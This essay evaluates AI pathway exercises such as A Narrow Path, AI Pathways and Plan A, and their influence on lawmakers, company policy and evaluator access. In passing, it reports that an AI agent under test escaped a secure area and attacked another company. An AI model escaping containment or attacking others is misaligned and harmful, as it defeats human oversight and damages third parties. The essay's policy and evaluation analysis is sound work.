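Since 2022, several non-profit organisations have described good futures with advanced AI and the steps that could lead to them. These AI pathway exercises are related to backcasting because they start from a desired future. The published versions usually run forward from the present, as a timeline or a series of phases, so readers can't easily tell how much backward reasoning went into them. Most of the exercises are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

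Four exercises stand out. In the Future of Life Institute's 2022 *Worldbuilding competition*, teams imagined a hopeful 2045 for up to $100,000 in prizes. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed laws and institutions to stop anyone building superintelligence for 20 years. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, published two scenarios under the name AI Pathways in August 2025. The AI Futures Project published the latest exercise, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 and calls it Plan A.

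| | Worldbuilding contest | *A Narrow Path* | AI Pathways | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries | ControlAI | Two authors and 26 named experts | Six authors |
| Desired future | AGI for at least five years, no major wars | No uncontrolled superintelligence, then stable international oversight, then "flourishing" | Either controllable AI tools or decentralised, defensive technology | Superintelligence, after a decade of cautious work |
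| Horizon | 2045 | 20 years for the first phase | 2035 | 2040 |
| Who has to act | Left to each team | Policymakers, at home and then internationally | Many different groups | The US and Chinese governments first |
| Follow-up planned or begun | Podcast and other media work | Lobbying campaign | Podcasts, events and more scenario material | Replies to critics, nothing firm after that |

Any exercises that governments or international bodies ran in 2025 and 2026 fall outside this comparison.

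### Who would have to decide what

The contest's organisers fixed the end state, a 2045 in which the US, the EU and China keep an uneasy balance of power and AI is changing the world sector by sector. Each team had to explain how the world got there, with at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022. A full timeline therefore had more than 40 events, but an event could be an invention for which nobody in particular was responsible. Teams also wrote two short stories about a day in 2045 and made a video, picture or piece of music.

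A joint team that included researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) won second prize in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The institute hoped the winning worlds would inspire "real-world initiatives". But when it made a podcast about eight winning entries, it said it was not endorsing any of them, so it was not going to argue for one of them to a government.

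ControlAI addressed *A Narrow Path* to policymakers. In the first phase of its plan, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that nobody can control. In the second, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. Only the third phase is about using AI to flourish. A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) went further in one respect by giving governments the full text of a treaty they could sign. It conceded that the treaty would require America to give up its technological lead and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

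AI Pathways presents two scenarios. In the first, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI out of powerful tools that don't act on their own. In the second, progress comes from decentralised groups that concentrate on defensive technology. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* calls the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements", which puts them somewhere between a backcast and a pair of exploratory scenarios. The institute also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting site, to turn milestones from both scenarios into questions, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. Those questions should show whether the milestones are reached, but not whether AI Pathways contributed.

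Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had already used the same name for a different project, a workshop on four scenarios for 2030, meant to help US policymakers judge the effects of possible decisions. That work was exploratory, and so were the 2025 scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, each of which has several possible endings.

#### Plan A

Plan A has the most detailed account of who decides what. Its authors expect that without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discusses a US president who faces the choice in 2028 or 2029 and seeks a deal with China. The deal has four principles:

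- **Buy time.** AI research continues at a steady pace, and nobody lets AI systems rapidly improve themselves.
- **Publish the research.** Companies disclose how they train their models, so that outsiders can check their safety work.
- **Spread the technology.** Other companies and countries are allowed to catch up, which prevents a monopoly.
- **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, the data centres built since it began are destroyed, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one.

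Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. In the mid-2030s, everyone would pause development once AI matched the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo also named steps officials could take sooner, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

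The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. On a later Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo explained why he had already changed his estimate. He told a reporter for Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". Organisers rarely forecast their own influence this frankly, and a later evaluator can check the forecast.

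A reader commenting on the announcement argued that the plan assumes political leaders will, by 2028, see AI as AI safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from relations with China. He doubted that most politicians think this way, and this may be the plan's weakest step. He also asked why a government that was so alarmed would leave the AI companies in private hands, since taking them over would be a simpler election promise. If he is right, the plan depends on leaders changing their minds, and none of its technical detail would bring that about.

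### AI 2027, a forecast with many readers

Before Plan A, the AI Futures Project had become well known for AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which very rapid progress toward superintelligence could end in human extinction. AI 2027 is a useful contrast with the pathway exercises because it is a forecast. It describes what the group thought was likely, without recommending it.

The audience for *AI 2027* is easier to document than the audiences for the other exercises. In its round-up of reactions, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 watched one interview with the scenario's authors. The website figure is the group's own count, and many visitors probably left long before the end. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Rodriguez and Cox wrote in 2026 that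 millions had read *AI 2027*, without giving a source.

The best-known reader of AI 2027 is JD Vance, the US vice president. In a May 2025 interview, transcribed as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, he said he had "actually read the paper" by an earlier guest on the programme. He didn't give its title, but Axios reports that he had read AI 2027, as do Rodriguez and Cox.

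The rest of the interview is a reason to give this limited weight. The interviewer, not Vance, brought up the idea of pausing AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know whether the government could do it, because China might continue and get ahead. He also expected AI to change the economy fairly slowly, and compared it to cash machines, which had not put bank tellers out of work. AI 2027 predicts nearly the opposite. He was worried about cybersecurity and about teenagers attached to chatbots, but there is no record of what he thought about any of these subjects before he read AI 2027.

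### Changed views

The AI Futures Project turned its forecast into a role-playing exercise that lasts about four hours, in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president, the head of an AI company and China. In its appeal for donations, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported that it had run about 35 of these exercises and that two people had told the team the exercise led them to change career path.

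A career change is a serious commitment, so it is better evidence of an effect than a good rating on a feedback form. But only two players reported one, and the 35 sessions had between 280 and 490 places. If nobody played twice, that is fewer than one player in a hundred. Others may have changed direction without telling the organisers, and the two who reported a change may already have been considering it.

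It is not known whether AI Pathways changed experts' minds, because nobody seems to have asked for their views before the project began. AI Pathways reports that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a future of controllable tools, at least for the near term. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this surprising, because when he surveyed people there, only one of 39 votes went to banning AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts had mostly seen the tools as an interim solution, and might have answered differently about a permanent ban.

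*AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, which also asked for funding, said that its scenarios had influenced thinking among officials at the OECD, the European Commission and national governments. This claim is too vague to check because it doesn't include the name of any official or any opinion that had changed.

#### British lawmakers

The strongest evidence of changed positions comes from ControlAI's lobbying. In December 2024 its staff began contacting British lawmakers. They briefed the lawmakers one at a time and asked them to sign a statement about superintelligence, and 125 had signed by 5 May 2026. About half of those who were not supporters before a meeting went on to sign. A public signature takes more commitment than an answer on a questionnaire, especially on a subject that many of these lawmakers had never heard of.

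These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026). Both writers disclosed that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that ControlAI's staff commented on the draft. They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight British campaigns, a kind of comparison that few backcasting evaluators have made, and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found.

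The ranking depends on who was counted. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in devolved legislatures, such as those in Scotland and Wales, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. That makes about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature law, also signed up about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 in about twelve months.

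| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | 87 |

ControlAI's result is still respectable, because it had about three people on this work, no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject, while the People's Pledge had experienced insiders and a sympathetic press. But counting only MPs, ControlAI was not unusually fast.

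It is also unclear how much of this to credit to *A Narrow Path*. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* says that the campaign plan, the Direct Institutional Plan, applies the book's principles. ControlAI was therefore continuing its own earlier work, so the lobbying counts as follow-up in Quist's sense. However, ControlAI's (2026) summary of its results credits the briefings and doesn't mention the book. An organisation founded to prevent superintelligence would probably have lobbied lawmakers even without the book.

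The statement the lawmakers signed describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security and asks the government to keep its earlier promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. It doesn't mention the 20-year halt or new international institutions proposed in the book, so the lawmakers did not endorse those proposals by signing.

### Money and further work

The largest documented sums went to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast AI 2027. By September 2025, after the forecast came out, the group had raised $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. Many of the donors who left comments on the appeal praised AI 2027. The money was for the group's own salaries and projects until the end of 2026, so it probably paid for much of Plan A.

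Plan A seems to have grown out of the forecast. In the same appeal, the group said its next project would likely be an alternative ending to AI 2027 in which the US government responds wisely, together with a "playbook" for officials. What it published in 2026 was close to this, although the plan had become a separate scenario that took a year to write. In between, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model and a post on early policy priorities for the US. In February 2026, it graded its own predictions for 2025.

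At least one other group drew on AI 2027. While preparing the European scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations consulted its own panel of experts and, informally, the AI 2027 authors.

The worldbuilding contest is the oldest of the exercises, so it has had the most time to produce later activity. Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists several related projects:

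- a screenwriting competition in October 2022
- a two-day event in February 2024 on institutions for the safe development of AI
- the podcast on the winning worlds, in 2024 and 2025
- a course in February 2025 that taught worldbuilding and backcasting
- AI Pathways, in August 2025
- an interactive website with 13 scenarios, some good and some bad, also in August 2025

The institute presents these as parts of one programme and doesn't claim that the contest caused the rest. It describes only the podcast as using a winning team's ideas, and it lists no initiative to carry out part of a winning world. If anything lasted, it was the practice of imagining hopeful futures. Something similar happened after Quist's household nutrition project, when teachers and researchers kept using the method even though everyone had dropped the visions.

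ControlAI's campaign is the largest of the later efforts to influence government decisions. The group had 9 to 15 employees during 2025 and early 2026. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and the staff of more than 90 offices in the US Congress. ControlAI also says that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff were among the witnesses. It doesn't say whether the Canadian committee had planned to look into AI anyway.

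### Laws and other decisions

There is no documented case of a government or company adopting a policy because of any of the four pathway exercises. The closest is an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that British MPs proposed on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it.

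This can be traced further than most claims about a vision's influence, from *A Narrow Path* to the campaign plan, then to the briefings, and finally to named MPs and a written clause. Without ControlAI, this particular amendment would probably not exist. But lgonza reported in May 2026 that the House of Commons had not yet considered it, and proposing an amendment does not commit the government to anything.

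ControlAI also had little access to the people who would have to agree. Lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but it spent most of its effort on lawmakers outside the government.

Events gave politicians other reasons to act. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Days later, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported that more than 125 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign and that members of both US parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Ahmed doesn't say that ControlAI had any part in the bill, although the group also works in Washington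 and the bill's name resembles that of the British amendment. The new British prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, called the appointment significant but didn't claim credit for it.

A more radical American bill raises the same problem of attribution. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders, and a pause on advanced AI until there are rules for it. The summary in the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) doesn't link the bill to any pathway exercise. According to Common Dreams, Sanders announced the bill while responding to warnings from people who work at AI companies.

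The bill's content doesn't suggest that he borrowed from the exercises either. *A Narrow Path* aims first for 20 years without superintelligence, and Plan A aims for it to arrive in 2040. A 20-year limit in a bill, or a rule that new data centres must be destroyed when a treaty fails, would be distinctive enough for an evaluator to trace. But a politician could easily think of a permanent ban without the exercises. They may still have helped to make the subject respectable in Congress, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

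A search found no material from the US Congress that cites AI 2027, though a citation alone would not have proved influence. The search did not cover budgets, company policies or other countries' laws, and there was no search for independent evaluations of the worldbuilding contest or AI Pathways.

It is also early to judge the effects of these exercises. By December 2026, more than four years had passed since the contest, about two since *A Narrow Path*, sixteen months since *AI Pathways* and five months since *Plan A*. The protein foods project had ministries and companies behind it from the start, yet the Dutch research councils took nearly three years after it to approve Profetas. *Plan A* projects that no president will face its main decision before 2028.

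## What an AI pathway exercise could realistically change

Nobody has yet traced a law or a company policy to an AI pathway exercise, so any estimate of what one could change must rely on older projects about food, land and water. The two exercises below are fictional, and their percentages are judgements. The reasoning behind each percentage is given in steps, so an organiser who thinks a number is wrong can identify the step they dispute.

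### A small exercise and a large one

The small exercise resembles the Dutch household nutrition project. In 2027 a university team spends €200,000 on two one-day workshops, where 25 people from companies, ministries, universities and campaign groups discuss who should oversee advanced AI in 2040. The team turns the participants' ideas into three visions, each with a different overseer: a public inspectorate, the insurance industry or a network of independent laboratories. The grant ends when the report comes out.

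The large exercise costs €2 million. Its one vision is that by 2035 outside evaluators can examine every powerful AI system from early training onward. A ministry, a research funder and two AI companies pay part of the cost, and senior people from each sit on the steering group. A national AI institute agrees at the start to employ two people to continue the work for five years after the exercise ends. The design copies the two Dutch projects that lasted, although three cases are too few to show which of their features mattered.

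The table gives the chance that each exercise has produced a result by one, three and ten years after it ends.

| Result | Small, 1 year | Small, 3 years | Small, 10 years | Large, 1 year | Large, 3 years | Large, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 75% | 70% | 65% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| New network | 20% | 25% | 30% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Funded programme | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 35% | 45% |
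| Changed rule or budget | 1% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Changed industry | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |

A result counts only if, without the exercise, it would probably not have happened, or would have come later or been clearly different. A network means people from at least three organisations who keep working on the subject with their own time or money, even if they later split up. A changed rule or budget can be a law, a standard, a company policy or a permanent budget line. A changed industry means most leading AI companies work differently. "Report only" means none of the other four has happened. One exercise can have several results, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

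Within a year of ending, the small exercise will most likely have produced a report, an academic paper and one or two funding applications. By the third year, the applications will probably have failed and the organisers will be teaching the method to students. By the tenth year, hardly anyone will remember the visions.

After a year, the large exercise will probably have a working network and a research proposal under review. After three years, it has about a one in three chance of having a funded programme, perhaps with a trial of new access terms at one company. After ten years, one of the two companies may well have withdrawn or changed owners. The most its organisers should hope for by then is to have changed a clause in a standard, policy or law, which has a one in four chance of happening.

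### Where the numbers come from

Participants in the household nutrition project wrote proposals together but dispersed when they got no funding. The small exercise would probably end the same way, so the estimated chance that it creates a lasting network is 30%. The estimate for the large exercise is 70% because its funders have already assigned money and staff. That estimate should drop to 35% if fewer than three organisations have anyone working on the subject six months after the last workshop.

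**Funded programme.** Suppose participants in the small exercise write three funding applications, as those in the household project did, and each has a one in ten chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Some winners would have found money for similar work anyway, so about half of the 27% counts as an effect of the exercise, which rounds to 15%. The backers of the large exercise have paid once and may pay again. If the chance of funding is 60% and three quarters of that is due to the exercise, the estimate is 45%. A written promise from a funder to consider a successor would justify a higher figure.

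In the comparison by van der Voorn and colleagues, none of the seven climate projects without a commissioner had results that entered a formal decision. Seven cases are too few to conclude that the chance is zero. Adding one success and one failure, a common correction for small samples, gives one in nine, or 11%. Halving that, because a plan may cite an exercise without having changed, gives the small exercise about a 5% chance of changing a rule or budget.

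All three climate projects that an authority had ordered entered a formal decision. The large exercise has weaker backing because its ministry and companies have paid for it but haven't promised to use it. Starting with a one in two chance that they use it, and halving that for the weaker backing, gives an estimate of 25%.

A Scottish study offers a rough check. *How can a research program influence public policy?*, by Jensen, Noles and colleagues, reviews ten years of work at the Centre of Expertise for Waters, which arranges research that public bodies request. A survey of people from 60 projects got answers about 34, and for 23 of these at least one respondent knew of an impact. That is 68% of the projects with answers, or 38% of all 60 if the others had no impact. Among respondents who knew of an impact, 61% said it concerned government policy. If the same share holds for projects, between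 23% and 41% affected policy.

The large exercise belongs near the bottom of that range because the Scottish bodies had asked practical questions and were waiting for the answers, which is an easier starting point than a vision for 2035. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check the reported impacts against actual policy changes, and that people with good experiences may have been more willing to reply.

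No follow-up of a backcasting project has found that the project changed an industry, and thirty years after the protein foods project, the Dutch still get most of their protein from animals. The large exercise has an estimated 2% chance of changing the AI industry, rather than zero, because a handful of companies dominate advanced AI. If several of them copied the exercise's terms into their contracts with evaluators, the estimate should rise considerably.

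All the figures for the large exercise rely on two projects that Quist selected partly because they had done well. Following up all sixteen backcasting projects in the same Dutch government programme would be the best way to correct for this. If only three of the sixteen had led to a funded programme, the 45% figure would be much too high.

### Decisions that were open in 2026

An AI pathway exercise is more likely to have an effect if somebody is about to make a decision it could inform. The table lists five kinds of decision and what an exercise could supply for each. These pairings are inferences from the older cases.

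| Decision | Who decides | What an exercise could supply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Foundations, research councils, ministries | A topic and a team ready to work on it | Competing proposals |
| Company safety policies | Executives and boards | Wording for a practice the company is already considering | Cost and rivalry |
| Outside evaluators' access | Executives, lawyers and security staff, in talks with evaluators | Model terms | Confidentiality |
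| Standards | Committees of companies, experts and officials | A first draft and a trial | Slow agreement |
| Legislation | Governments and legislators | A definition or a clause | Finding a sponsor |

Research funding is the easiest target because funders make many small decisions, and one enthusiastic programme manager can be enough to change one. It is the only target that the small exercise has a realistic chance of influencing. The other four targets usually require someone inside the deciding organisation who wants the result, and the large exercise has such people on its steering group.

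#### How evaluators got into the companies

Decisions about AI can change quickly, as outside evaluators' access to models shows. Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the company's approach to such assessments. In February and March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, study their most capable internal models. OpenAI still kept control over what outsiders published. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

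The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent became public in July. In September Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators, and then on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee-like access". On 29 September six AI firms and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise.

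The agreements gave less than he had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of another research group complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the agreements fell short of the pledge but welcomed them because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily.

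A chief executive made the promise in public, and negotiators then settled what it meant in practice. Workshops planned from 12 September would have come far too late to influence the negotiators, but an organiser who already had model terms, with rules on interviews and internal messages, could have sent them to both sides that week.

Suppose the large exercise had published its vision in May 2026. By November, agreements at two leading companies would have matched it closely, but that match alone would not show that the exercise had influenced them. Companies had been widening access since at least February, and the attack and Anthropic's pledge explain the timing. The idea was also older. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) credits several people and organisations with having argued earlier that testing the finished model is not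 enough. To claim an effect, the organisers would have to trace a particular term in the agreements to their draft, such as Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

Two related decisions remained open. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, so a good draft would have little competition. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If officials write binding rules, they will probably borrow from what the companies already do, so the terms of the first pilots matter more than their length suggests.

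### Does the older evidence apply to AI?

One reason to expect more from an AI exercise is that so few people have to agree. The protein foods project needed food companies, supermarkets, farmers and millions of shoppers to change what they did to reach its target. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading advanced AI companies fitted around a single White House table. An exercise that persuades three or four of them could have more effect than any food project could. The Scottish study supports the general point that senior people matter, as a researcher told Jensen and colleagues that one project might have achieved much less without such senior people on its steering group.

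Quick decisions also help an organiser who is ready. In Scotland, some research affected policy because it arrived while officials were still deciding. Ordinary procurement would have been too slow. If AI companies can settle access terms in nine weeks, an exercise may have its first effects within a year.

But many others also want the attention of these few decision-makers, so having few people to persuade helps only those who can get a meeting. ControlAI rarely got one with British ministers, and the organisers of a typical university workshop would probably do no better.

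Commercial rivalry can speed up some changes and discourage others. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within weeks, and it might have moved more slowly without a competitor to answer. A practice that makes a company look responsible and demands little of it can therefore spread quickly. But a company that slows down a product on its own may lose customers, so an exercise that proposes such steps would need all the main companies to act together, or a government to compel them.

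Secrecy at AI companies makes it harder for an exercise to influence decisions and harder for researchers to detect that influence. Participants from companies may be unable to tell a workshop what their employer is planning, so the group may base its pathway on a mistaken picture of the present. Years later, outsiders may be unable to read the messages that record why a company changed its policy. According to NPR, even Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Quist could interview people from Unilever and DSM about research that had ended, but a similar study of AI companies might yield much less information.

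Fast technical change may be the most serious problem. Profetas, the successor to the protein foods project, started more than three years after that project ended. With the same delay, research following an AI exercise that ended in December 2026 would begin in early 2030. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It met its previous goal, an automated research intern, on schedule in September 2026. If it meets the next one too, a programme that recruits fifteen doctoral students in 2030 to study how humans can check AI research would start about two years after that research had changed.

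Organisers can reduce this risk by tying steps to events rather than dates. A deadline such as "before a company lets AI systems run experiments without human approval" remains usable if progress speeds up or stalls, while "by 2030" may not. Organisers can also secure money for the successor in advance. Neither measure helps if the vision stops making sense.

A well-connected AI exercise could probably change something sooner than the evidence from food and water suggests, but the change would probably not last as long. A company can withdraw a voluntary arrangement as quickly as it made it. If the AI companies on the large exercise's steering group were already negotiating with evaluators, its chance of changing a rule or budget within a year might reasonably be 10%, double the figure in the table. There is no similar reason to raise the ten-year figure, because AI development could make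 almost any agreement from 2027 obsolete by then. The differences between AI and food hardly matter for the small exercise, which has no way to reach the people who decide.

### Exercises that aim at learning or public debate

Some organisers aren't trying to change a decision, so it would be unfair to judge them by whether rules changed. Even the household nutrition project taught individual participants something. A workshop may be worth holding if a legislator learns to tell a forecast from a vision, or understands for the first time why two companies might race each other, even if the law never changes.

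There is also a democratic argument for running the exercise without powerful sponsors. People who can act on a result tend to pay for the exercise, and they can limit what gets discussed. The protein foods project ruled out discussion of eating less meat. Similarly, if AI companies help to fund an exercise, its organizers might be reluctant to consider futures in which companies build fewer powerful systems. Without such sponsors, a project can examine these futures and invite people the companies' plans would affect, such as translators or teachers.

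Nobody can name every important decision in advance. Researchers had argued for giving evaluators deeper access well before the Hugging Face attack, and their arguments were available when executives suddenly needed a response. Public debate may have a similar delayed effect, by making an idea familiar before anyone in power wants it.

This last argument could be used to justify any exercise, so organisers who aim at learning should say who is supposed to learn what. They could ask participants to explain a problem in writing before the workshop and again a year later, and ask similar people who didn't attend to do the same. The small exercise costs €8,000 for each of its 25 participants, while the role-playing sessions based on the forecast AI 2027 take only about four hours. If people learn similar things from both, funders who want learning should choose the cheaper format.

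### How to make the impact testable

Most evaluators start too late to establish what would have happened without the exercise. Gardner, Barela and Bontoux (2024), in *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight*, a guide for professional futurists, recommend starting while a project is still being planned and collecting baseline data for a later comparison. They also note that many programmes spend 10% of their budget or less on evaluation. That would be up to €200,000 for the large exercise, enough for a serious study, and up to €20,000 for the small one, which might pay for a baseline and a few interviews. A funder with several small projects would therefore do better to pool their evaluation budgets.

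Before the first workshop, the organisers should name three to five decisions they hope to influence, who will make them, and the likely dates. For the large exercise, one might be the terms on which a particular company renews its agreement with an evaluator. The person evaluating the exercise then records the current terms, what each organisation already plans to change, and how likely the organisers think each change is with and without the exercise. Several outsiders who know the field should also estimate these chances, because organisers have a reason to be optimistic. If everybody gives a change an 80% chance without the exercise, the organisers can't take much credit when it happens.

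If companies refuse to reveal their plans, they could deposit a dated statement with a lawyer or a university archive and agree to its release after three years. The delay would protect commercial secrets, and the evaluator could use a written record instead of relying on memory.

People who control money, contracts or rules should take part from the beginning. A company should send the person who signs its agreements with evaluators, not only a colleague from public relations. Their presence makes an effect more likely but harder to prove, since a company that sends such a person may already intend to act. The baseline record allows whoever assesses the exercise to separate its effect from that prior intention.

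Organisers should also arrange a successor project before the exercise ends. A funder could reserve €500,000 of the large exercise's €2 million and release it within three months if outside reviewers consider the participants' plan sound. This would avoid the three-year wait that followed the protein foods project. The evaluator would have to exclude the reserved money from the funds the exercise attracted, because its release wouldn't show that the exercise had convinced anyone new.

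Interviews after one, three and ten years should include people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The interviewer should start from a decision, as Pot did with Dutch water investments, and ask where a clause in it came from before mentioning any workshop. Gardner and colleagues describe a "survey with placebo", which compares real foresight groups with one that doesn't exist. An evaluator could adapt it by listing several reports, one of them fictitious, and asking officials which influenced them. If 30% credit the large exercise and 20% credit the fictitious report, most of the apparent influence is politeness or poor memory.

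A comparison with decisions that the exercise did not try to influence would be even more convincing. Suppose the participants in the large exercise agree on twenty proposals of similar importance, and the two staff at the institute promote ten of them, chosen by lot. After three years, companies or governments have adopted five of the ten promoted proposals and three of the others. If promotion made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about one time in three, whereas a split of seven to one would occur only about one time in a hundred. The test has limits, because the adoption of one proposal can make another more likely, and because it measures the effect of the promotion and not of the workshops, which produced all twenty. It would still be better evidence of cause than any existing follow-up of a backcasting project.

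Publication also has to be settled at the start, before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The funder can put the fee for an independent evaluator's ten-year follow-up in a separate account, and keep a public list of every exercise it has supported, with the due dates for the reports. If the organisers have moved on when the follow-up is due and nobody can find the participants, the evaluator should publish a page saying so, to keep the failure on record.
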